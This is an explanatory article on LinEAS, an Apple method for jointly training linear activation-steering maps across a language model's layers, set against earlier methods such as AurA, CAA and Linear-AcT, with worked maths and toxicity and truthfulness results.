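# LinEAS: Xavier Suau and colleagues' method for learning activation steering across all layers at once

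## From expert neurons to Linear-AcT: Suau's steering work from 2022 to early 2025

LinEAS, short for linear end-to-end activation steering, is a method for changing what a language or image model produces without changing its trained weights. Pau Rodríguez, Xavier Suau and six co-authors at Apple published it in 2025. The method learns how to rescale and shift numbers inside the model from a few dozen examples of the behaviour to avoid and the behaviour to encourage. Suau and various colleagues had been developing that idea for several years, on open models released between 2019 and 2024. LinEAS is hard to follow without knowing those earlier methods, though the figures reported for them are now out of date.

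A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, to compute new lists from the ones it receives. Each number in these lists is called an activation, and the unit that outputs it is a neuron. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, and some rise and fall with recognisable features of the text, such as whether it is about football or contains an insult.

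Activation steering exploits this. *Steering by Influence* (2026) defines it as directly modifying a model's activations while it runs, by adding to them or removing them; some of the methods below also multiply them. Fine-tuning, the more familiar way to change a model's behaviour, trains the weights further on examples of the desired behaviour. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) point out that this requires gathering data, takes extra computing time and may weaken the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning also yields a single model with a single set of guidelines, whereas a user can turn a steering adjustment up, down or off. Steering has drawbacks too, since it requires access to the model's internals and too much of it ruins the text.

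### Expert units

The work that led to LinEAS began with the search for individual neurons that track a concept. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) proposed that trained language models contain such "expert units". Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) turned the idea into a working procedure in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, published at the ICML conference in 2022.

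They describe a concept with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and a similar number that do not. They run all the sentences through the model and record each neuron's highest value in each sentence. They then treat that value as a classifier score and rank the neurons by how reliably their highest scores go to sentences with the concept. The top-ranked neurons are the expert units. To bring the concept into generated text, they overwrite the top k units with the average values those units take when the concept is present, regardless of the prompt, so the later layers compute as though the concept were already in the text.

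Steering took very few units, sometimes only three in a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. For prompts of the form "The nurse said that", Suau and colleagues counted how many units it took to make "he" and "she" equally likely. When they induced the concept "woman", the median was 15, or 0.0067% of the units they examined. Overwriting too many units can make the text worse. With 200 "bird" units overwritten, a larger GPT-2 ended up repeating the word "bird".

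Setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept, so the method could add football to a story but could not remove insults from one. This limitation mattered for safety.

### AurA: turning neurons down

*Whispering Experts* revisited that failure and found that zeroing the neurons most associated with toxic language helps a little, provided only a few are zeroed. When Suau and colleagues zeroed every neuron in the model MPT-7B that separated toxic from non-toxic sentences better than chance, perplexity (how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from about 6 to more than 1,000. They attribute this to the loss of everything else those neurons carried.

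Their remedy, AurA, damps each neuron in proportion to how well it detects toxicity. The measure of detection is the AUROC: the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gives the neuron a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AurA multiplies the neuron's output by

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

and leaves alone any neuron at or below 0.5. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 therefore keeps half its output, and a perfect detector falls silent. There is nothing to tune, and because the factor is constant one can build it into the model's weights, at no cost when the model runs.

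AurA's headline result is on Mistral-7B, where it cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for the model to complete, and raised perplexity by 0.72. This is a slightly odd result to highlight, because on the same model the cruder zeroing method, with a well-chosen number of neurons, cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7 and raised perplexity by only 0.54. AurA did better on Falcon-7B, cutting toxicity by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.1 for zeroing. The argument for AurA is that it worked on every model in the comparison without a search for the right settings.

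### Three rivals from other groups

Other researchers were meanwhile steering whole layers or components of layers, and three of their methods recur as comparisons for LinEAS.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (CAA), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) feed the model pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer shows a given behaviour. They average the difference in activations at one layer, multiply it by a strength the user chooses, and add the result back while the model generates text. CAA involves no training. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

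ITI-C comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The method trains a linear classifier on the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to tell true answers from false ones. It then shifts the outputs of the heads with the most accurate classifiers along the classifiers' directions. This was the weaker of two variants the paper tried. It raised LLaMA-7B's score on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 34.8%, while a variant using a simple difference in means raised it to 42.3%. A method that beats ITI-C may therefore still fall short of the best version of ITI.

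ReFT is closer to fine-tuning. In *ReFT* (2024), Wu, Arora and colleagues freeze the model's weights and train an edit to its activations on prompts with known good outputs. Their main variant uses a "low-rank" edit, which overwrites the activations along only a handful of directions. It uses 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a standard method for fine-tuning with few trained parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still counts a version with four directions as a competitive baseline.

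### Activation Transport

CAA and ITI-C both add a constant to all of a given neuron's values, which changes their average but not their spread. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, measured activations in Google's small model Gemma2-2B and found that toxic and non-toxic sentences produce different spreads as well as different averages. A constant shift can therefore push a neuron's values into a range that rarely occurred in training, with unpredictable effects later in the model. Their alternative, Activation Transport (AcT), appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and at the ICLR conference in 2025. AcT estimates a function, called the steering map, that changes the values from a source set (say, toxic sentences) so that they are distributed like the values from a target set (non-toxic ones).

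Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that deals with this problem. Its goal is to move one collection of values onto another with the least total movement, measured here by the square of the distance each value travels. For single numbers, the best way is to match the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. If the source values are 0 and 2 and the target values are 1 and 5, matching them in order gives a total of 1 + 9 = 10, while matching them crosswise gives 25 + 1 = 26. The average squared distance under the best matching is the square of the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, a quantity that LinEAS later uses as its measure of error. Because the matching depends only on rank, the source and target sentences can be unpaired, meaning that no source sentence has to correspond to a particular target sentence.

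An exact transport map would have to store the whole distribution for every neuron, and a model can have millions of them. Linear-AcT, the practical version of AcT, settles for a straight line:

T(z) = ωz + β

with one scale ω and one shift β per neuron. Each sentence contributes one value per neuron, averaged over its tokens. Sort the n source values as a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ and the n target values as b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, then choose ω and β to minimise the sum of (bᵢ − ωaᵢ − β)². This is ordinary least-squares regression on the sorted pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, where m_a and m_b are the two averages. Putting that back in and solving for ω gives

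ω = Σ(aᵢ − m_a)(bᵢ − m_b) / Σ(aᵢ − m_a)².

Suppose that a neuron outputs 4, 0 and 2 on three source sentences and 5, 9 and 1 on three target sentences. Sorted, these are 0, 2, 4 and 1, 5, 9, with averages 2 and 5. The deviations from the average are −2, 0, 2 and −4, 0, 4. So ω = (8 + 0 + 8) / (4 + 0 + 4) = 2, and β = 5 − 2 × 2 = 1. The map T(z) = 2z + 1 sends 0, 2, 4 exactly to 1, 5, 9. Real data will not fit a line this well, so the map will only approximate the target values. A mean shift of the kind CAA uses would add 3 and produce 3, 5, 7, which has the right average but half the right spread. AurA would leave this neuron unchanged, because its source values exceed its target values in only two of the nine possible pairings.

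The user can also apply part of the map. With a strength λ between 0 and 1, the neuron's new value is

(1 − λ)z + λT(z).

Setting λ = 0 changes nothing, and λ = 1 applies the full map. At λ = 0.5, the source values 0, 2 and 4 become 0.5, 3.5 and 6.5, halfway to their fully mapped values. CAA and ITI-C also have a strength setting, but it is a multiplier with no natural upper limit. In Rodríguez and colleagues' toxicity tests, ITI-C worked best at a strength of 8 on Gemma2-2B and 3 on Llama3-8B, settings that could be found only by searching. Linear-AcT worked best at λ = 1 on both models.

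When Linear-AcT is used to remove a behaviour rather than add one, it changes only activations within the range found in the source set. The line is fitted to a few hundred sentences at most, so there is little reason to trust it outside that range. In the example above, an activation of 6 would stay at 6.

The main result is again about toxicity. Over 1,000 completions from RealToxicityPrompts, Linear-AcT reduced the share that a classifier flagged as toxic from 4.17% to 0.56% on Gemma2-2B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%. But a plain mean shift, fitted in the same way and at the same layers, reached 0.54%, so this experiment gives no evidence that the scale helps. Experiments that added concepts such as "football" or "cloud" to generated text give better evidence for it. Linear-AcT produced the concept most often at a strength of about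 1, where the theory predicts the full effect, while the mean shift needed about 2.5 and ITI-C about 5.

### One layer at a time

Linear-AcT computes each layer's map using only that layer's activations, even though each layer's output affects the layers after it. Suppose the neuron in the worked example is in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 2 copies it. In the unsteered model, both neurons have source values 0, 2, 4 and target values 1, 5, 9, so both receive the map 2z + 1. When both maps are applied together, the first turns 0, 2, 4 into the target values 1, 5, 9. Layer 2 copies these, and its map doubles them and adds 1, giving 3, 11, 19, well above the targets, although each map would be correct if applied alone.

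Rodríguez and colleagues saw this problem and fitted the maps in sequence. They fitted the first layer's map, ran the sentences through the model again with that map in place, fitted the second layer's map to the recomputed activations, and continued to the last layer. Each map was then at least fitted to the activations it would receive. The measured benefit was small. On Gemma2-2B, with maps at the layers where the method worked best, toxicity was 0.65% when they fitted all layers at once and 0.56% when they fitted them in sequence, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On Llama3-8B, the figures were 1.38% and 1.35%.

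Sequential fitting also sets each layer's map without considering its effect on later layers, and never revises it. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, the March 2025 preprint that introduced LinEAS, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues call the sequential procedure a partial solution and blame layer-by-layer fitting for steering that generalises poorly to new prompts. The small gains from sequential fitting leave room for doubt about that explanation. Sequential fitting may be too weak a remedy, or interactions between layers may matter less than the explanation assumes. LinEAS trains all the maps together, on the assumption that the remedy was too weak.

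## March 2025: how LinEAS trains all layers together

Pau Rodríguez and colleagues posted the LinEAS preprint on 11 March 2025. It had seven authors, all at Apple, and a footnote credits Rodríguez and Xavier Suau with equal contributions. In October 2025 Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, now joined by Valentino Maiorca, issued a much revised version titled *LinEAS: End-to-end Learning of Activation Steering with a Distributional Loss*. They presented it at NeurIPS that year and released their code.

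The new title drops the word "sparse", and the new abstract no longer mentions combining maps for several concepts. The method stayed the same between the two versions, but the experiments changed a good deal. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), restates the October version with some useful clarifications. The preprint asserts that layer-by-layer fitting causes poor generalisation, but the thesis treats this as a hypothesis.

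### What joint training adds

Suppose a layer-1 neuron outputs 0 on source text and 1 on target text, and a layer-2 neuron doubles that output. Maps fitted separately add 1 at layer 1 and 2 at layer 2. When both are applied on source text, the layer-2 neuron outputs (0 + 1) × 2 + 2 = 4, which overshoots its target of 2, as in the earlier copying example.

Sequential fitting fixes this case. Once the layer-1 map is in place, the layer-2 neuron already outputs 2, so its own map doesn't need to change anything. Sequential fitting is good enough whenever each map can match its target exactly. It can fall short when a map can only come close, because some of the possible small errors do more harm in later layers than others.

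Suppose that a layer-1 neuron outputs 0 and 2 on two source sentences and 0 and 4 on two target sentences. For simplicity, suppose also that maps can shift values but not scale them. The best shift for layer 1 alone is 1, which gives 1 and 3 and misses both targets by 1. Now let ten neurons in layer 2 each output the amount by which the layer-1 value exceeds 2, or 0 if it doesn't. Their targets are 0 and 2. After the layer-1 shift, they output 0 and 1 on the source sentences, and a layer-2 shift can't widen the gap between those values. The best layer-2 shift is 0.5, which leaves an average squared error of 0.25 for each of the ten neurons. Adding the layer-1 error of 1 gives a total of 3.5.

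Joint training would pick a layer-1 shift of about 1.7. This raises the layer-1 error to about 1.5, but the layer-2 neurons now output 0 and 1.7, so their combined error falls to about 0.2 and the total error drops to 1.7. Sequential fitting cannot reach this solution because it fixes the layer-1 map before it computes anything at layer 2.

These numbers favor joint training. Only experiments can show how often real networks contain such trade-offs and how much they affect the generated text.

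### A training step

LinEAS keeps the model's own layers frozen and inserts a steering map after each layer it targets. Writing f₁, f₂ and so on for the frozen layers and T₁ to T_L for the maps, the steered model computes

output = f_{L+1}(T_L(f_L(… T₁(f₁(prompt)) …))).

Each map has the same form as in Linear-AcT, T(z) = ωz + β, with one scale and one shift per neuron. In the toxicity experiments, the maps are applied after the model's normalisation layers, which keep activations at a stable size. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, the maps have roughly 200,000 trainable numbers in total.

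Before training, LinEAS runs the target sentences through the unmodified model and stores their activations at every targeted layer. It needs to do this only once, because the maps never act on the target sentences. At each training step, it runs the source sentences through the model with the current maps in place, so a source sentence's activations at layer 5 already reflect the maps at layers 1 to 4.

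At each targeted layer, a loss function measures how far the steered source activations are from the stored target activations. LinEAS adds up these losses over all neurons and layers. Standard backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each scale and shift would alter the total. The correction to an early map therefore depends on the losses at its own layer and at every later layer it affects. LinEAS adjusts all the maps slightly to reduce the total, then begins the next step.

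The loss does not depend on the model's final output. LinEAS generates no text during training and does not use a classifier to check for toxicity. It relies on the assumption that a model will write non-toxic text if its internal activations resemble those for non-toxic text.

*Steering by Influence* notes that LinEAS keeps Linear-AcT's averaging over each sentence's tokens. Within a layer, averaging before or after applying the map gives the same result, because the map only scales and shifts. But averaging loses information, since a neuron that responds strongly to a single insult can have the same average as one that responds weakly to every word.

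### The loss

For each neuron, LinEAS uses the squared Wasserstein distance between the steered source values and the target values, which with n sentences in each set is

(1/n) Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where uᵢ and bᵢ are the sorted steered source values and target values. For the neuron in the Linear-AcT example, with source values 0, 2, 4 and target values 1, 5, 9, the loss before steering is (1 + 9 + 25)/3 = 35/3, or about 11.7. The map 2z + 1 brings it to 0.

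Linear-AcT computes that map directly from a formula. No such formula exists once the maps interact through the model's layers, so LinEAS has to approach the map in steps. If this neuron were the only one, and training began from the map that changes nothing (ω = 1, β = 0), one step at LinEAS's usual learning rate of 0.1 would move ω to about 2.73 and β to 0.6, reducing the loss from 11.7 to about 2.6. That step overshoots the correct scale of 2, and later steps would bring ω back down.

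The sorting runs across sentences, separately for each neuron, as Maiorca correctly describes. The preprint's phrase "along the feature axis" is misleading, because sorting that way would rank different neurons against one another within a single sentence, which would not match the preprint's own formula.

Because the loss compares neurons one at a time, it does not measure how they vary together. Suppose that two neurons output (0, 0) on one source sentence and (1, 1) on another, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on two target sentences. Each neuron outputs one 0 and one 1 in both sets, so the loss is zero, even though the two neurons always agree on the source sentences and never agree on the target sentences. The loss is a type of sliced Wasserstein distance. The usual version would be above zero in this example because it also compares the points along directions that combine neurons, while LinEAS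 uses only the directions of the individual neurons.

*TraceRouter++* (2026), a method for moving unsafe activations towards safe ones, also transports each coordinate separately. The result may not match the joint distribution when the coordinates depend on one another, and *TraceRouter++* reports a gap of about 31% between separate and full joint transport. That figure was measured on the activations the method selects, so it cannot be assumed to hold for LinEAS. A gap between distributions also does not necessarily mean worse text.

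Maiorca defends the simpler loss on the grounds that neurons far outnumber samples. A layer has thousands of neurons, and the experiments use 32 sentences per set. A loss that compares whole activation vectors would have to estimate a distribution in thousands of dimensions from 32 points, whereas each one-neuron distance compares 32 numbers with 32 others. Maiorca reports that adding up one-neuron distances gave more robust estimates and better steering than alternatives such as Sinkhorn divergences, which approximate optimal transport between whole vectors. This argument is sensible for small samples but weaker when a user has thousands of examples, a situation LinEAS was not designed for.

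Summing the loss over layers also covers part of the gap. In the example above, a neuron in the next layer that adds the two together would output 0 and 2 on the source sentences but 1 and 1 on the target sentences. The loss there is 1, and joint training passes that error back to the earlier maps. Any dependence that later layers turn into a difference in a single neuron will therefore show up in the loss.

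The maps would still limit LinEAS even if its loss detected every dependence between neurons. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) points out that Linear-AcT cannot rotate activations, and LinEAS has the same limit. Scaling and shifting two neurons separately can reverse the sign of their correlation but cannot change its strength, unless a scale is set to zero. The frozen layers between the maps mix neurons, so a map can change correlations in later layers, but only in ways the frozen weights allow.

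The loss also has no term for what the maps do to text that needs no steering, an omission that may matter more in practice. The map 2z + 1 correctly turns a source value of 2 into 5, but it would also turn a 5 on harmless text into 11. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) combined LinEAS's joint training with small classifiers that set the steering strength for each input. When trained on the original loss alone, the classifiers set a strength close to 1 for every input, which is just ordinary LinEAS. The method therefore adds a penalty for changing activations where no steering is needed.

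### Selecting neurons and layers

Rodríguez and colleagues reasoned that steering should touch as few neurons as it can, since whatever it leaves alone keeps working as before. A map with scale 1 and shift 0 changes nothing, so they add a penalty for departing from those values. The penalty is a sparse group lasso, an existing statistical tool that combines two terms:

R₁ = Σ (|ω − 1| + |β|), summed over all neurons, and

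R_G = Σ √d (‖ω − 1‖ + ‖β‖), summed over layers.

In R_G, ω and β are the lists of scales and shifts for a whole layer, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries, and d is the number of neurons in the layer. R₁ encourages individual neurons to drop out, and R_G encourages entire layers to do so. A setting γ controls the penalty's weight relative to the loss.

Ordinary gradient descent works poorly with such penalties because it pushes small values towards zero but tends to overshoot back and forth without reaching it exactly. LinEAS uses proximal gradient descent, which splits each step in two. It first updates the maps using the loss alone, then shrinks the result by a rule that can set values to exactly zero.

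For R₁, the rule is soft-thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount τ and sets it to zero if it would cross. Suppose τ is 0.1 and three neurons in one layer have scales of 1.4, 1.5 and 0.95, which differ from 1 by 0.4, 0.5 and −0.05. Soft-thresholding turns these differences into 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so the third neuron is no longer scaled.

The rule for R_G then multiplies the layer's whole list by 1 − τ/length, or by zero if that factor would be negative. The length of (0.3, 0.4, 0) is 0.5, so with the same τ the factor is 0.8, and the departures become 0.24, 0.32 and 0. In a second layer with departures of 0.13, 0.14 and −0.05, soft-thresholding leaves 0.03, 0.04 and 0, a list of length 0.05. This length is below τ, so all three scales return to 1. If the shifts also go to zero, LinEAS no longer steers that layer.

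(Textbook versions of the procedure multiply both thresholds by the learning rate, and the group threshold by √d as well. The algorithm printed in the preprint includes neither factor, so its values of γ may not carry over to another implementation.)

The penalty also shrinks the values it doesn't set to zero. In the example, the loss alone would have given a departure of 0.5, but the penalty reduced it to 0.32. Statisticians often deal with this by refitting, which means training the remaining values again without the penalty. Rodríguez and colleagues tried refitting, saw no improvement and left it out.

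In principle, joint training has its clearest advantage in selection across layers. In the doubling example, a shift of 1 at layer 1 makes any shift at layer 2 unnecessary, and an unnecessary shift only increases the penalty. Separate fitting cannot account for this, because it computes the layer-2 map as though layer 1 were unsteered.

In the preprint, R₁ and R_G have separate weights. In the later version, according to Maiorca, setting both to 1 and tuning only γ gave an adequate range of results. Although the preprint has "sparse" in its title, its main toxicity results use γ = 0, which switches the penalty off and leaves nearly every neuron steered. Rodríguez and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of joint training. In separate runs on Qwen2.5-7B, they found that steering about 1% of the neurons reduced toxicity by a similar amount.

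### Settings and cost

For the toxicity experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues drew 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments with toxicity labels. They trained for 1,000 steps, using all the sentences at every step, and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 along a cosine curve. With 100 steps, the maps had only a mild effect. With 10,000, the model's general performance deteriorated, which they attributed to overfitting. That is plausible, since they were fitting some 200,000 numbers to 64 sentences.

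Training by backpropagation is much slower than using a formula. The preprint compares LinEAS with ITI-C, Linear-AcT and an oracle baseline, LRTC-RL. LRTC-RL fine-tunes the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward from the same toxicity classifier that is later used to score the results. The October version adds a second oracle baseline, LoFIT-RL, which outperformed LRTC-RL and replaces it in the main results. Maiorca's new timings cover LoFIT-RL but not LRTC-RL.

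| Method | Preprint, March 2025 | October 2025 version, as given by Maiorca |
|---|---|---|
| ITI-C | 4 s | 37 s |
| Linear-AcT | 16 s | 30 s |
| LinEAS | 564 s | 500 s |
| Reinforcement-learning baseline | 5,940 s (LRTC-RL) | 27,300 s (LoFIT-RL) |

The later timings are for Qwen2.5-7B on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The preprint doesn't name the model or hardware, so differences between the columns are hard to interpret, but the orders of magnitude within each column are clear. LinEAS took 35 times as long as Linear-AcT in the preprint and 17 times as long in the later version, but still finished in under ten minutes. The reinforcement-learning baselines took about an hour and forty minutes and about seven and a half hours.

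A user trains LinEAS once for each behaviour. During generation, it needs one multiplication and one addition per steered neuron, the same as Linear-AcT. In the notes to their code, Rodríguez and colleagues write that a shorter training run of 50 steps, with a higher learning rate than in the paper, gives good results for most of the image concepts they tried.

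## Toxicity in language models: the 2025 results and later tests

LinEAS takes minutes to train, while Linear-AcT takes seconds, so the extra time is justified only if LinEAS steers noticeably better. Rodríguez and colleagues argued for LinEAS mainly with tests on toxic text, using four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Every method in the comparison learned from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw comments. Each steered model then completed 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and responded to the 2,546 prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). TET is the harder test, and some of its prompts are outright requests for abusive text, such as a racist rap. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa labeled each output as toxic or non-toxic.

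A model that writes gibberish would score well on these tests, because random words rarely count as toxic. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU. CAA and ReFT failed these checks. When CAA steered every layer of DeepSeek-7B, for example, toxicity on RTP fell to 0.07% but perplexity passed 1,000. Maiorca points out that both methods are designed for paired examples, which the toxicity data do not provide. Prompting the models to continue the text in a non-toxic way made three of the four more toxic on RTP.

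The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs on RTP, then on TET. The oracle column shows the reinforcement-learning baseline, which is LRTC-RL in the March rows and LoFIT-RL in the others.

| Model and version | Unsteered | ITI-C | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, both versions | 4.00 / 13.39 | 1.17 / 7.15 | 1.60 / 7.76 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 0.40 / 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, both versions | 3.00 / 23.09 | 1.87 / 18.16 | 1.50 / 13.88 | 1.07 / 12.70 | 0.37 / 4.36 |
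| Qwen2.5-7B, October 2025 | 3.92 / 25.16 | 2.63 / 19.98 | 2.72 / 21.64 | 1.95 / 14.95 | 1.10 / 7.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, March 2025 | 3.92 / 25.16 | 2.97 / 20.68 | 2.25 / 16.04 | 1.88 / 15.39 | 1.30 / 6.59 |
| DeepSeek-7B, March 2025 only | 4.30 / 18.62 | 2.83 / 15.18 | 2.23 / 11.08 | 2.30 / 12.09 | 1.97 / 5.07 |

LinEAS had its best result on Gemma2-2B. Out of 1,000 completions on RTP, about 40 were toxic without steering, 16 with Linear-AcT and 7 with LinEAS. LinEAS did little damage to the model. MMLU accuracy fell from 53.03% to 52.22%, and perplexity rose from 14.79 to 15.46. On the other models, too, LinEAS lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point.

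The other March results are much closer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, LinEAS's lead over Linear-AcT was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT did slightly better on both tests, again within that variation. The October results, as Maiorca reports them, do not include DeepSeek-7B.

The preprint's abstract also describes LinEAS as on a par with far more involved fine-tuning. This is roughly true for Gemma2-2B, where LRTC-RL reached 0.83% on RTP and 3.47% on TET, but not for Qwen2.5-7B, where LRTC-RL left 6.59% of TET outputs toxic and LinEAS left 15.39%. In the October version, LoFIT-RL is well ahead of LinEAS on all three models. Maiorca more accurately writes that LinEAS matches the oracle in preserving the model's abilities but removes less toxicity. The oracle has an unfair advantage because it is trained to score well on the classifier used to evaluate it, but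 its results still show that LinEAS leaves a good deal of removable toxicity.

The October version adds a user study, which provides a small piece of evidence that does not depend on the classifier. People preferred the continuations from LinEAS in 57.7% of cases, against 18.4% for Linear-AcT and 11.7% for ITI-C.

### Where the maps go

Rodríguez and colleagues gave each method the placement that suited it best, putting the maps after the normalisation layers for LinEAS and on the outputs of the attention blocks for Linear-AcT and ITI-C. The preprint also reports results for all three methods with the same placement.

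When the methods were applied after the normalisation layers, toxicity was much lower with LinEAS than with Linear-AcT or ITI-C. On DeepSeek-7B, LinEAS reduced toxicity on TET from 18.62% to 12.09%, while Linear-AcT raised it to 24.29% and ITI-C to 28.13%. On Gemma2-2B, toxicity was 4.02% with LinEAS, 7.32% with Linear-AcT and 10.00% with ITI-C.

The results for attention outputs were more mixed. LinEAS came last on Gemma2-2B, with 8.78% toxicity on TET, compared with 7.76% for Linear-AcT and 7.15% for ITI-C. It had the lowest TET toxicity on the other three models, but it reduced the general performance of the two largest. Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly three points of MMLU accuracy, and its perplexity rose from 10.67 to 12.52.

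Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that LinEAS is more robust to the choice of layer. This is fair in that LinEAS never made a model more toxic at either placement. The choice still matters, because on Gemma2-2B the worse placement leaves more than twice as much toxicity on TET as the better one.

Placement may also explain why Linear-AcT's toxicity on TET for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 16.04% in the March version to 21.64% in the October version, which turned a narrow lead for LinEAS into a wide one. Maiorca writes that Linear-AcT steered the attention outputs. Yet its October results (21.64% on TET, perplexity of 11.42 and MMLU accuracy of 72.18%) are close to the March results for Linear-AcT after the normalisation layers (20.57%, 11.64 and 72.21%). The March results for the attention outputs were 16.04%, 10.77 and 73.56%. If the October run did use the weaker placement, that accounts for much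 of the wider lead. I would treat the March gap as the safer estimate.

The comparison after the normalisation layers is the best evidence for joint training, because both methods use the same kind of map in the same places. But LinEAS's advantage there could also come from how it fits the maps. Linear-AcT's formula fits each neuron's 32 pairs of values as closely as a line can, including any noise, while LinEAS learns in small steps, which may stop it from fitting all the noise. Training each layer's map on its own with the same small steps would help distinguish the two explanations. The preprint does not include this test, but its experiments with more data offer a clue.

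### How many examples

LinEAS's advantage largely disappears with 1,024 sentences in each set instead of 32. On TET, Linear-AcT did slightly better than LinEAS on three of the four models: 9.39% against 9.49% on DeepSeek-7B, 11.61% against 12.56% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 13.60% against 13.92% on Qwen2.5-7B. LinEAS did better than Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, with 3.46% against 6.08%, but ITI-C did better than both, with 2.68%.

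These figures contradict two claims in the table's caption in the preprint: that LinEAS outperforms every other method on TET "by a large margin", and that it preserves MMLU accuracy better than Linear-AcT on all models. The second claim is true only for DeepSeek-7B. The caption also lists 0.68% for Linear-AcT on RTP with Gemma2-2B, where the table has 1.07%, so it may describe an earlier set of results.

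For the October version, the team varied the number of sentences from 1 to 1,024 on Qwen2.5-7B. Maiorca reports that LinEAS did best with little data and changed little from 32 sentences up. LoFIT-RL became unstable above 128 sentences, though the team had kept its training settings fixed.

The same pattern is clearer in an experiment on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from a model. Rodríguez and colleagues used questions with wrong answers as the source set and questions with right answers as the target set, then tested the steered models on held-out questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the right answer, followed by its MMLU accuracy.

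| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT, 32 samples | LinEAS, 32 samples | Linear-AcT, 1,024 samples | LinEAS, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 / 74.3 | 32.2 / 59.2 | 40.1 / 73.9 | 42.6 / 73.8 | 39.6 / 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2 / 61.0 | 27.2 / 32.1 | 32.3 / 60.3 | 32.9 / 60.2 | 31.8 / 60.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | 21.2 / 53.0 | 24.9 / 27.6 | 24.2 / 52.1 | 25.7 / 51.4 | 23.8 / 52.4 |

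With 32 samples, Linear-AcT made both Qwen models less truthful and sharply reduced the general knowledge of the two smaller models, leaving Gemma2-2B close to the 25% expected from guessing. LinEAS improved truthfulness on all three models with little loss of general knowledge. With 1,024 samples, Linear-AcT recovered and outperformed LinEAS, which did not improve with the extra data.

This recovery matters for the preprint's central hypothesis. If Linear-AcT failed mainly because it does not account for how layers affect one another, more data should not fix the problem. Yet in this experiment, with maps at all the normalisation layers, it did. Noise in small samples therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, and LinEAS's main strength may be that it works well despite such noise. Joint training could still explain this, but these experiments do not establish that it does.

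### Steering fewer neurons

The sparse runs on Qwen2.5-7B also used 32 sentences per set. Rodríguez and colleagues gradually strengthened the sparsity penalty and recorded the support, the share of neurons that the maps still change. With the support down to about 1%, or roughly 1,000 neurons, steering was enough to reduce toxicity, and perplexity and MMLU accuracy both improved.

This suggests that most of the changes in the full version don't reduce toxicity and do a little harm elsewhere. A repeat with 1,024 sentences gave similar results at a support of 1% to 5%. But both experiments used the same model, so the result may not hold for others.

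### Tuned rivals and selective steering

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), which first appeared in December 2025, tests LinEAS. Suau and Rodríguez are among its four authors, so it is not an independent check, but its comparison is more favorable to the rival methods than the one in the LinEAS preprint. The preprint ran CAA only at a fixed strength of 1. For DSAS, the team tried a range of strengths for every method and chose the strength that removed the most toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

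The table shows the resulting toxicity on TET, as reported in the July 2026 revision. The unsteered figures are higher than those in the LinEAS papers, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| ITI | 16.50% | 6.97% | 18.76% |
| CAA | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
| LinEAS | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
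| CAA with DSAS | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |
| LinEAS and DSAS trained together (better of two variants) | 5.18% | 0.91% | 12.89% |

Plain CAA, which only adds a constant vector, beat LinEAS on two of the three models. The preprint's dismissal of CAA therefore depended heavily on the settings it used.

The new comparison has its own bias, because it places LinEAS's maps on the attention outputs. The DSAS team attributes this choice to the LinEAS preprint, although the preprint found that LinEAS worked better on the normalisation layers. In a further test at a strength of 1, moving the maps to just after the attention block's normalisation cut LinEAS's toxicity on Gemma2-2B from 6.50% to 5.24%, with almost no change in perplexity and slightly better MMLU accuracy. CAA's lead on that model might shrink or vanish with the better placement.

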